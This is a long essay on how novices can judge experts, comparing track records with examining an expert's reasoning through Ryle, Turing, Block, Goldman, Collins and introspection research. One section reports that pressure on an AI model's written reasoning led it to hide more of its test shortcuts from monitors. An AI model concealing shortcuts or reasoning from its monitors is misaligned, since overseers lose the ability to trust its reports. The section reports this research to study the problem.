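A person also has to pick the relevant rule out of thousands and fit it to the situation. A soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's strategic principles may still be a poor general. Practice often comes before theory. People made good arguments before Aristotle wrote down the rules of argument, and a witty person may have no recipe for making jokes.

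For Ryle, a skill is a disposition that shows itself in indefinitely many ways. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye, an observer can check whether it was luck by watching the next few shots, seeing what happens when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and looking at the soldier's past record. The soldier's explanation of a miss and advice to a neighbour are also evidence. A modest number of different performances is usually enough to tell skill from luck, but a single one is not, because even a drunk can make a brilliant chess move by chance.

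For Ryle, intelligence takes more than good results. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but neither is intelligent. A skilled person notices mistakes, corrects them and improves on what worked. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark does this at every step, whereas someone strolling along a pavement walks from habit. Ryle supports judging people by their behaviour, but by much more of it than a Brier score records. An assessor who followed him would want to hear the forecaster explain a failed forecast.

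The regress argument correctly rules out the view that every skilled act begins with a separate act of intelligent deliberation. But a process can lead from evidence to answer without being deliberate. A radiologist's visual system may compare patches of light and dark on a mammogram without the radiologist considering any rule. The radiologist doesn't make this comparison cleverly or stupidly, so no earlier act of thinking is needed to guide it, and no regress begins. The argument is therefore a good reason for an assessor not to equate an expert's inner reasoning with the rules the expert can recite, but it is no reason to think there is nothing to examine.

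Ryle's defenders might answer that this changes the subject. He said that people who judge a performance intelligent are inquiring into capacities and habits, not causes. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended cognitive psychology, admitted that he was "in trouble" if it is a mistake to answer Ryle's questions by describing mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* reports that Julia Tanney has argued that Fodor's replies to this objection fail. Even if Tanney is right about what "skilful" means, a hospital that wants to know why its radiologists miss small tumours is asking about causes.

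### Turing's test of performance

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published a year after Ryle's book, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about performance. He thought that trying to answer the original question from the ordinary meanings of its words would end in something like an opinion poll, which he called absurd.

His replacement was a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern version, the Turing test, the machine pretends to be human and the judge has to tell it from a real person.

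Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail his test. He therefore treated passing as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary.

Language models have passed such tests. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that, in experiments by Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of games when it was told to adopt a persona. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that other versions of the test have given different results.

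The result of such a test depends partly on the judge. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned their father, the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A behaviourist can answer that better judges would not be fooled for long, but this leaves open whether even a perfect judge with an unlimited choice of questions could settle the matter by conversation alone.

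### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that conversation could not settle whether something is intelligent. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. So that his argument would not depend on a minor flaw in the behaviourists' definition, he first gave them the best one he could, which was the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Because this requires only a capacity, a paralysed person who cannot reply and a clever person who pretends to be stupid can both still count as intelligent. The definition also does not rely on a judge who might be fooled, since Block assumed for the sake of argument that somebody could define "sensible" satisfactorily.

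Block then described a hypothetical machine that meets this definition. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is huge but finite. The machine's programmers list every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth.

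The machine has a sensible reply to every question, however clever the judge is, but all it does is search a list. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent. The difference would have to lie in how they produce their replies.

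One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block assumed that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller version stores only one reply to each remark, so the possibilities multiply only on the judge's turns. With fifty such turns, there would still be 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

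Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition and an imaginary case can refute a definition. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, pointing this out would be enough to refute the definition, even without offering a better one.

Another objection is that the machine works only for tests up to a fixed length. But people die, so nobody could pass a five-hundred-year test either. A behaviourist could say that people would go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. Block answered that this relies on facts about people's inner mechanisms, which behaviourists wanted to avoid.

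Daniel Dennett suggested revising the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. This rules out the lookup machine, at least if the search has to avoid exponential growth altogether. But Block pointed out that it does so by placing a condition on the inner process, which concedes his main point.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Such a fault might show in how the machine talks about the present. If the programmers finished their list last year, it contains nothing about this morning's news. Block thought that the machine could play someone who had been cut off from the world, like Robinson Crusoe, or that the programmers could keep updating it.

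Block's case is persuasive against the claim that intelligence is nothing but a capacity for sensible conversation, but much less so against using conversation as evidence of intelligence. A list of 10⁷⁵⁰ branches is not a serious explanation of how a person or machine of ordinary size replies sensibly for an hour. However, Block did think that a small store of replies, combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might match the conversation of people who were bored or not paying attention.

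### Would a lookup table be an expert?

Expertise differs from intelligence because much of its value to other people lies in being right. Suppose a clinic describes each patient by ten yes-or-no findings. There are 1,024 possible combinations, and a team of excellent doctors could write a table listing the best treatment for each. A patient who only wants the right treatment has no reason to prefer a thoughtful doctor to a table with no errors.

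Goldman's definition of expertise requires success on new questions, but no question is new to a lookup table that already contains every answer. If the table still isn't an expert, that must be because it has no beliefs and no skill in applying them, and we couldn't detect that from its answers. A behaviourist could call the table an expert, and someone who disagreed could still sensibly follow its advice.

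Few fields are this small. Forty yes-or-no findings allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and real patients do not arrive as a list of forty findings. So when a doctor does well on many fresh and varied cases, memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, and the record is better evidence of a more general ability.

Copying is a more realistic problem than memorising everything. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, a story Block had heard was true. Jones plays black against one and white against the other, and repeats each grandmaster's moves against the other. Both games therefore have the same moves, so Jones either wins one and loses the other or draws both, and he always scores one point out of two. An assessor who looked only at his results would take him for a grandmaster's equal.

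A junior doctor who phones the same specialist about every difficult case could build an excellent record in the same way, but the good results would stop when the specialist retired. An assessor can expose both Jones and the doctor without studying their thoughts, by making Jones play one opponent at a time and taking away the doctor's phone. These are still tests of performance, but the assessor has to suspect copying before thinking of them.

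### Being right without being able to say why

Philosophers who study knowledge have a parallel dispute about people who are reliably right but cannot give reasons. In the simplest form of reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer knows nothing about that process. Goldman, whose account of the novice's problem concerns reasons for trusting experts, is also a leading defender of reliabilism.

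Philosophers often use the example of a chick sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females. In their version, the sexer is nearly always right but cannot say what distinguishes the two, and may even be wrong about which sense is involved. Many people feel that such a sexer knows which chicks are male. If they are right, knowledge does not require being able to give reasons. Many real chick sexers, however, examine the chick's vent and can describe what they look for.

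Laurence BonJour used an imaginary clairvoyant, Norman, to argue that reliability alone doesn't justify a belief. Norman's power is completely reliable under the conditions in which he uses it, but he has no evidence for or against clairvoyance, or for thinking that he has it. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought it was irrational for Norman to believe this, because from Norman's point of view the belief was no better than a hunch.

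Keith Lehrer made a similar point without the paranormal, using the example of Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly implanted a thermometer in Truetemp that gives him thoughts about the temperature, and he has never checked them. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, he is right, but Lehrer denied that he knows it. On Lehrer's view, accurate information is not knowledge if the person has no grounds for thinking it accurate.

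Reliabilists have answered in several ways. Goldman argued that Norman should have been suspicious, because if he had such a power, he should expect to find that his unexplained beliefs kept checking out, and he has no such evidence. Goldman therefore adds the condition that a belief is not justified if the person had another reliable way of thinking available that would have led them to give it up. Other reliabilists accept that Norman and Truetemp know, and attribute the contrary intuition to the strangeness of the stories. Ernest Sosa distinguishes basic knowledge, which needs only a reliable ability, from reflective knowledge, which also needs some understanding of why the ability can be trusted.

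The dispute matters less for choosing an expert than it first seems, because the assessor is the one who needs reasons. Someone who checks 200 of Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature against a good thermometer, and finds every one within a degree, has a strong reason to believe Truetemp's next report, even if Truetemp himself has none. If Truetemp sees the results, he has the same reason. BonJour and Lehrer made their characters look irrational partly by denying them a track record, which output-only assessment supplies.

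But the track record does not show how the device works. In Lehrer's story, its sensor sits on Truetemp's scalp. If he puts on a woollen hat, the sensor may register the warm air under it while he keeps reporting the temperature just as confidently. Someone who had checked only his bareheaded reports would have to know about the sensor to foresee this error. Truetemp's reliability is enough to make him worth consulting, but he cannot warn anyone when his reports are no longer reliable.

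### People who can talk like specialists

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied people who can discuss a specialist field but cannot work in it. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade among gravitational-wave physicists. He could not do their calculations, build their equipment or contribute to their papers, but he found he could take part competently in their technical conversations.

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability interactional expertise and contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. They also hypothesise that someone who has learned only a field's language can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a full practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They do not claim that anyone can learn the practice itself by talking. A person might learn to understand tennis perfectly from conversations with players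 and still be unable to return a serve.

To test the idea, they adapted Turing's parlour game. In one version, a blind judge questions a blind person and a sighted person pretending to be blind, and tries to tell them apart. In the reverse version, the judge is sighted and a blind person pretends to be sighted. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) report in *The Modified Imitation Game* that blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. This is probably because blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people seldom talk to blind people.

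Collins and Evans began these tests to find out where their hypothesis failed and were surprised that it survived. But the evidence is weaker than it could be, because some participants played several roles and the analysis treated their results as independent. The judges also wrote their own questions, so some pretenders may have had an easier time. Arsal and colleagues therefore gave everyone the same task, describing their thoughts while crossing a street, and had a separate group judge the descriptions one at a time. They too found evidence that people can acquire this kind of understanding through immersion.

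Collins also took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist asked seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field both answered. According to *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, a go-between relayed the emails to hide who had sent them. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

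In 2015, when he had been seeing much less of the physicists, Collins tried a more elaborate test. Nine people, including him, answered eight new questions, and markers gave each answer from 1 to 4 points without knowing who had written it. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, gives these average totals out of 32:

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists familiar with the subject | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
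|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above physicists from neighbouring fields, whose answers averaged little better than "unconvincing". The social scientists with no background in the subject could hardly tell anyone apart. The groups were tiny, but the gap between Collins and the astronomers was large.

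One of Collins's mistakes came from out-of-date knowledge. When asked why a future detector should go underground, he cited changes in air density caused by wind. Physicists had accepted this explanation a decade earlier but had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. When he marked the answers, he thought the physicists had got it wrong. He blamed his loss of contact with the community, which suggests that this sort of expertise needs continual updating from people who do the work.

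An argument from 2000 suggests that Collins was doing more than repeating what he had heard, unlike Jones with the grandmasters. He and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, disagreed about whether LIGO could scale up a 40-metre prototype to 4 kilometres without more research on noise. Barish said that the prototype had already reached nearly the sensitivity required. Collins asked whether it had used power recycling, which increases the light in the detector. It hadn't, but the larger detector would, and Barish agreed that the change could introduce new noise, though not of a fundamental kind. Collins had taken his general case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he had to see for himself which question would answer Barish's point, and someone who was merely echoing would have found that much harder.

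Still, his success depended on the limits of the test. In the original version, the organisers asked no personal questions, removed obvious clues from the style of the answers and banned mathematics. A single calculation could have given him away. A conversation may be a fair sample of the work of a peer reviewer or a manager, who makes technical judgments in words, but it leaves out the most important part of the job for someone who has to align a laser or remove an appendix.

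Collins and Evans do not treat passing the game as a requirement for interactional expertise, partly because most of their results compare groups rather than individuals. A reviewer in American Scientist objects that their work does not show a juror or a patient which experts to trust, or how much interactional expertise is enough. The 2015 marks support this objection, because reading the answers would not have helped someone with no background in the field.

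Because of language models, a judge can no longer assume that a person or system that talks like an insider has spent years among insiders. Collins had argued that computers could not be intelligent because nobody could bring them up in a human community. Yet *Cultural Competence in Context* reports that a model passed a Turing test in Finland. In earlier imitation games there, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it difficult to pass as majority Finns. The studies had different participants, so they do not show that the model understands Finnish life better than the Finnish Somalis do.

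## The case for examining an expert's reasoning

Truetemp could be right about the temperature every day and still be unable to warn anyone that a woollen hat would spoil his reports. Supporters of examining an expert's reasoning think many track records have the same weakness. A record shows how often an expert was right, but an assessor who doesn't know why can't tell which changes in circumstances would make the expert less reliable.

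### A cue found in only one hospital

Suppose two radiologists, Novak and Osei, look for pneumonia on chest X-rays at the same hospital. Patients who are too ill to leave their beds are X-rayed with a portable machine, which prints a small "P" in the corner of the image. The letter appears on the images of 90 out of 100 patients with pneumonia and 10 out of 100 without it. Novak relies on this letter without realising he does. He gives a 90 percent chance of pneumonia when the letter is there and 10 percent when it isn't. Osei looks for cloudy patches in the lungs. She also gives a probability of either 90 or 10 percent, and she is right just as often.

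Both doctors are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.09. Each can tell patients apart and would repeat their answer if they saw the same image again. Colleagues who had picked up Novak's habit would agree with him. Even the swap test that Alur and colleagues used in emergency departments could count in his favour. If the hospital's data didn't record which machine took each image, the test would correctly show that Novak knew something the data left out.

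Suppose both doctors then move to a hospital that uses portable machines on half its wards, regardless of the patients' illnesses. The letter now appears on half the images of patients with pneumonia and half the images of patients without it. Osei's score is still 0.09, but Novak's rises to 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50 percent. Someone who knew how Novak read X-rays could have predicted this before he saw any patients there, while someone who knew only his scores would have to wait for him to make mistakes.

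Knowing Novak's method would also have helped at the first hospital. Suppose the ten patients who had the letter on their images but no pneumonia were all in bed with broken hips. Novak gave each of them a 90 percent chance of pneumonia, and he would give the next patient with a broken hip the same chance. He is right about 90 percent of patients overall, but his opinion of that patient is worthless. An assessor could discover this from results alone by scoring patients with broken hips separately, but would need a reason to pick out broken hips rather than hair color or day of admission. Knowing that Novak relies on the letter would give the assessor that reason.

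Reasons can also help separate knowledge from luck when there are few results. Suppose 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions. One of them has a method that always works, and the rest toss coins. On average, about one coin-tosser will get all ten right, so a person with a perfect record has only about an even chance of having the method. If an assessor who hears people's explanations approves of a real method 80 percent of the time and a lucky guesser's story 20 percent of the time, the assessor's approval multiplies the odds by four. This raises the probability that the person has the method to about 80 percent.

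Two more correct answers would also multiply the odds by four, because a coin-tosser gets two in a row right one time in four. So in this example a good explanation provides as much evidence as two more correct answers. It saves a lot of time if the next two questions will take ten years to resolve, but very little if they will resolve tomorrow. The benefit also depends on the assessor being able to tell a real method from a plausible story, which is hard for a novice.

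### What a novice can do with an argument

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric and esoteric ones. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and a novice may be able to check them. Esoteric statements belong to the field, and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Some use technical terms the novice doesn't understand, but the novice can't check even the ones that are clear.

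This second sort is easy to overlook, as in Köhler's argument about smokers on *Anne Will*. Any viewer could follow the argument, but few could check his figure for how much gas smokers inhale, or say whether short bursts of a gas affect healthy smokers in the same way as years of low exposure affect people who are old and ill. A novice who finds an argument easy to follow may therefore think they have checked it.

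Goldman then describes two ways an argument can give a novice good reason to believe its conclusion. In direct justification, the novice has good reason to believe the premises and to think they strongly support the conclusion. Suppose a surveyor tells a homeowner that a bedroom wall is damp because the gutter above it is blocked. The homeowner climbs a ladder, finds the gutter full of leaves and watches rainwater run down that part of the wall. The surveyor's expertise then hardly matters, because the homeowner can see most of what the surveyor saw.

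Examining an expert's reasons can at best give a novice direct justification for the expert's conclusion, but Goldman thinks novices will seldom get it when experts disagree. Many of the premises are esoteric. Novices are also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion, which is often what the experts dispute.

In indirect justification, the novice uses the argument as evidence about the person making it. Suppose two experts are debating, and the first offers an apparent rebuttal whenever the second presents evidence, but the second never answers the first's evidence. Although the novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably infer that the first expert probably knows more or has better methods, since that would explain the difference. From this, the novice can infer that the first expert's conclusion is more likely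 to be true. Goldman calls this a non-conclusive sign of expertise.

In indirect justification, the novice judges a performance, and Goldman has the novice refer to the expert's "argumentative performance". The novice doesn't learn how either expert reached a conclusion, only how well each copes with the other's objections. This is closer to scoring the experts than to examining their reasoning, and it is a poor way to score them because the novice, unlike an examiner with an answer key, can only give credit for having a reply, not for a correct one. An expert could do very well by answering every objection with a citation to a study that doesn't exist.

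Goldman is even more cautious about judging experts by their style. An expert who answers quickly and smoothly may have considered the objections before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression without the knowledge. In a footnote, he cites Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people can make a lot of money from it, as sophists did in ancient Greece and expert witnesses can in adversarial courts. The warning applies to the nitrogen oxide debate, where the better-qualified man was the awkward speaker.

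### Clear boxes and black boxes

A novice who can't follow an expert's argument might still be able to find out whether the expert was in a position to develop good judgment. *Evaluating expertise*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, calls this a "clear box" approach, which looks for the properties that make an expert accurate. A "black box" approach, in the post's terms, looks only at how accurate the expert's past predictions were. The post recommends the clear-box approach when a track record is missing or incomplete, and as a way to estimate how far someone's expertise extends, find likely errors and learn from the expert. A third option is to rely on other people's opinions of the expert, but then somebody has to judge those people by one of the first two methods.

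The post suggests looking at five factors, partly inspired by what makes an AI system perform well. Here is how Novak might do on them.

| Factor | What the assessor asks | Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Has the expert had plenty of quick, accurate feedback? | Thousands of X-rays, with test results a few days later |
| Incentives | Does the expert want to find the truth and report it honestly? | Yes, because mistakes harm his patients |
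| Compute | Is the expert intelligent, attentive and open to other perspectives? | Yes |
| Effective thinking | Does the expert have good methods for learning and catching errors? | Apparently |
| Time | How long has the expert thought about the subject? | Fifteen years |

The post combines the factors by multiplying them:

expertise ≈ data × incentives × compute × effective thinking × time

Because the factors are multiplied, a very low value for one can cancel out high values for the others. A brilliant and honest person who has spent thirty years on a subject without ever finding out whether their answers were right gets a low score. That is sensible, but multiplication also compounds the assessor's errors. If each of the five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of nearly five.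 In the post, the formula is a rough heuristic, and the importance of each factor varies by topic. The accompanying online calculator uses guessed weights and covers cases ranging from a dog considering the topic for a moment to Einstein devoting his life to it.

Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers who were sceptical of expert judgment and researchers who admired it came to agree that expertise develops only under certain conditions. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* lists three of them: an environment with reliable relationships between cues and outcomes, fast and accurate feedback, and enough motivation for structured practice. Because the first condition depends on the environment rather than the person, an assessor can reject some claims to expertise without examining anybody's record or arguments. If nothing available today reliably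 predicts which party will govern a country in forty years, for example, no amount of talent or practice will make someone an expert on that question.

These conditions are harder to use for choosing between people in the same field. One commenter on the forum post, who coaches schoolteachers, replied that data on teachers' performance is nearly always noisy, irrelevant or biased, and that even golf instructors can't find out which of them improve their students most. In such fields everyone will do badly on the feedback condition, but the assessor still has to pick someone.

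A more basic limitation is that none of the five factors describes how Novak reads an X-ray, which is why he does well on all of them in the table. The post does ask whether an expert's feedback is statistically biased, and feedback from a single hospital may well be, but an assessor would find the problem only by going on to ask how hospitals differ. Knowing the five factors is more like knowing that an experienced and honest company made a steel tape, whereas a white-box model of the tape explains how heat changes the reading.

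Another commenter made a similar objection, calling the factors "proxies" and arguing that a real clear-box assessor would check some of the expert's claims to estimate how accurate the rest are. The commenter's example is the medieval philosopher Ibn Tufail, whose metaphysics is hard to refute but who also wrote that men can be born from mud. This check gives a novice some direct evidence, as long as the claims that can be checked are representative of those that can't. They may not be, since a philosopher who is wrong about biology might still be right about metaphysics.

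An evaluator can also get closer to the process by watching what an expert pays attention to. *Necessary conditions for expertise*, another forum post, describes a designer called Maria who can't walk down a street without noticing that a dry cleaner's sign is badly aligned or that an advertisement uses a beautiful typeface. It advises hiring her rather than Bob, who passes similar things without thinking about them. A recording of Novak's eye movements might show that he always glances at the corner of the image, which no score or CV would reveal. Novak himself would probably give the wrong answer if asked what he relies on.

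### Whether people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They pointed out that people can give their mother's maiden name at once but can't say how they retrieved it. Earlier psychologists had suggested that the same was true of more complicated thinking, and Nisbett and Wilson looked for evidence.

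Much of the evidence came from experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour and asked them how they felt. In one, people received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to do it again. The experimenters told some of them that the research was very important and gave others a feeble reason, little more than curiosity. The people given the feeble reason learned faster the second time and had weaker skin responses to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. But they didn't report significantly less pain than the others.

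In another experiment, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had chosen freely tended to move towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students said they had held their new opinion all along. Students in a control group remembered their old opinions accurately. The students whose opinions had shifted could report what they now believed but did not notice the change, so they could hardly have explained it.

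Most of the studies in the review found no significant difference in what people reported, even though their behaviour or bodily responses had changed. Nisbett and Wilson also wrote to the researchers to ask how closely reports and behaviour were correlated. Only three still had the data to answer, and in all three the correlation was close to zero.

*What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes the best-known example, in which researchers in a shopping mall asked passers-by to compare four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one. When the researchers asked them to explain their choice, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

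Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who describe their own reasoning are usually applying a theory about what would cause such a judgment, rather than observing the reasoning itself. For example, shoppers know that people choose stockings for their quality, so they give quality as their reason. On this account, reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. Even an accurate report comes from a theory that happened to fit, not from observing the process.

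Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain their choice. In some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, so that people were holding the face they had rejected. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Those reasons could not have been accurate reports of how they had chosen, but they sounded much like the explanations people gave without a swap.

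Critics of Nisbett and Wilson have replied that the two never clearly defined the processes people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's own experiments showed that people had some access to their reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to observe. Interpreting that study calls for care because the researchers detected the effect of position by comparing many shoppers' choices. No individual shopper could see that pattern, and some who chose the pair on the right might have chosen it wherever it was. A shopper who says "it felt smoother" may be accurately reporting the experience that settled the choice, without knowing that position influenced the experience.

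The experiments also differ from most expert work, so they don't show that experts' explanations are generally false. The stockings were identical, so there was no good reason to prefer any of them, and the other studies deliberately used influences that people wouldn't suspect. A radiologist, by contrast, has spent years learning to notice and name particular features of an image. By Nisbett and Wilson's own account, the radiologist should often explain a diagnosis correctly, because those features are noticeable and plausible causes of the judgment.

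It does show that explanations are least reliable where an assessor most needs them. Osei correctly says that she diagnosed pneumonia because of a cloudy patch in the lung. Novak would probably say the same, and sincerely, because a cloudy patch is a plausible reason to diagnose pneumonia and a letter in the corner isn't. An interview would therefore not distinguish them.

This problem affects some uses of an expert's reasons more than others. If a novice can check the premises and see that they support the conclusion, it doesn't matter whether those premises were what convinced the expert. The homeowner on the ladder can believe the surveyor's explanation even if the surveyor first made a lucky guess and thought of the gutter afterwards. But someone who wants to predict where an expert will go wrong needs to know how the expert actually reaches conclusions, and a good argument invented later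 doesn't show that.

### Testing a suspicion about someone's reasoning

Anyone who suspected that Novak relied on the letter could cover the corner of some X-rays and ask him to read them again. He would then have to guess, and would be right about half the time. A doctor who is right 90 percent of the time would get 14 or fewer out of 20 correct in only about 1 percent of such tests, while a guesser would do so in 98 percent. Twenty images would usually be enough to expose him without relying on his explanation.

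As with Jones's copied chess moves, the assessor needs a suspicion before testing performance. This approach answers much of the objection that self-reports are unreliable. It also gives supporters of output-only assessment some of what they want, since the assessor uses results to check whether the suspicion is correct. But it can fail. If Novak relied on some other, unsuspected oddity of the images, covering the corner would make no difference. A correct idea about process can also be of little use. For example, fit to the correct arithmetic rule did not predict which students calculated most accurately.

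### Written rationales and forecasting accuracy

Researchers can use forecasting tournaments to check whether explanations are useful even if they don't faithfully describe how forecasters think. Forecasters often write a short rationale for each probability, so researchers can look for features of these texts that correlate with accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein classify such features as behavioural measures, along with how active forecasters are and how often they update. They rank five categories roughly by how strongly each is related to skill, and behaviour comes third, after accuracy and closeness to other forecasters but before psychological traits and signs of expertise. The ranking applies to whole categories, so rationales alone may be more or less strongly related to skill than behavioural measures as a group.

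Karvetski and colleagues (2021) used computer text analysis to compare rationales by forecasters of very different ability. The best forecasters more often weighed conflicting considerations and used comparison classes, meaning they looked at how often similar events had happened before. For example, someone judging whether a president will lose office this year might start with the share of presidents who lose office in a typical year. This is a reasonable approach, and it would be surprising if it were unrelated to accuracy.

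The researchers needed scores to find these features, as they did with the other habits of good forecasters. The text analysis also doesn't show that the forecasters reasoned as they wrote. A forecaster might settle on a number by instinct and then look up a comparison class to justify it. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that these relationships, like those for all their measures, are correlations, so they are more useful for selecting forecasters than for helping them improve. They may also become less useful for selection once people know about them. If an organiser gave places to people whose rationales mentioned comparison classes, applicants would soon learn to mention them, which is much easier than improving a Brier score.

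### AI models that write out their reasoning

Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading this text can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at actions and outputs. However, training can make the text less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. By the end, the model used terms related to shortcuts 61 percent less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions had risen by 26 percent. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed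 roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

More capable models may also write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, can solve more without writing out the steps. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect written reasoning to become harder to rely on as models improve. Anyone judging a model by its reasoning therefore needs evidence besides the model's own account, as they would with Novak. But Google's results don't favour judging by scores alone either, because a shortcut that earns full marks looks like a success in a track record. Google's researchers could count the unmentioned shortcuts only by examining how the solutions worked.

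## Who can mark an expert's answers

Anyone who scored Novak and Osei had to know which patients had pneumonia. Compiling any track record requires knowing which answers were right, and a novice often can't tell. In *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, Herrmann (2022) imagines a novice watching two mathematicians write out their answers to a problem she can't solve. If they disagree, she can't tell who is right. Watching them answer fifty more problems wouldn't help, because she couldn't mark those either.

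### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman raises an objection to his own suggestion that novices use track records. A claim that a novice can check hardly seems to need an expert, and one the novice can't check is no use in a track record. He answers that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it later. For example, ordinary people today could only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such claims right can infer that this person has a way of knowing that other people lack, without finding out what it is.

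Similarly, a driver who can't fix an engine can still tell whether it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. Luck is also a poor explanation for many such successes, because there were so many possible wrong answers. Goldman mentions doctors choosing among tens of thousands of medicines and engineers working out the steps to land a spacecraft on the moon. If 10 medicines out of 10,000 would cure a patient, someone picking at random would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing one of them. A single cure would then be about as unlikely by luck as ten correct guesses in a row on yes-or-no questions.

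The novice also has to know what would have happened without the expert, because patients, unlike engines, often recover without help. Suppose a doctor prescribes a herbal tea to 100 people with colds, and 95 are well within ten days. Every patient can confirm the recovery, but the record is no evidence of the doctor's skill if 95 in 100 people recover that fast without the tea. Goldman allows for this by asking whether treated systems recover faster than untreated ones, but a single patient can't make that comparison. So pointing to patients who get better only partly answers Socrates, who thought that only a doctor could judge another doctor's treatments.

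The reply therefore works best for astronomy, weather forecasting, engineering, repairs and treatments with quick, dramatic effects. It doesn't help with claims that laypeople can never check, such as a historian's account of why a war began, or with estimates of the sea level at a date nobody alive today will see. It also doesn't help people who can't look up a record, such as a juror listening to rival expert witnesses. Goldman suggests that a few experts with proven records can support trust in many others, because they can train people and vouch for colleagues. That works only if the proven experts are also good at teaching or at judging others, which are separate skills.

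In mathematics, software can do some of the marking. The proof checker Lean lets an outsider confirm a proof without judging its author. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a specialist, reports that about 45 percent of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Someone who can read the code still has to check that it states the same theorem as the paper, and in about 38 cases it didn't state the paper's main theorem.

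### How scientists rate each other

Scientists can mark a colleague's answers against their own opinions, which Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. In indirect calibration, they mark the answers against the opinions of other people they have already rated directly. Goldman points out that both methods start from the scientist's own opinions. A scientist who is wrong will therefore tend to give high marks to colleagues who are wrong in the same way.

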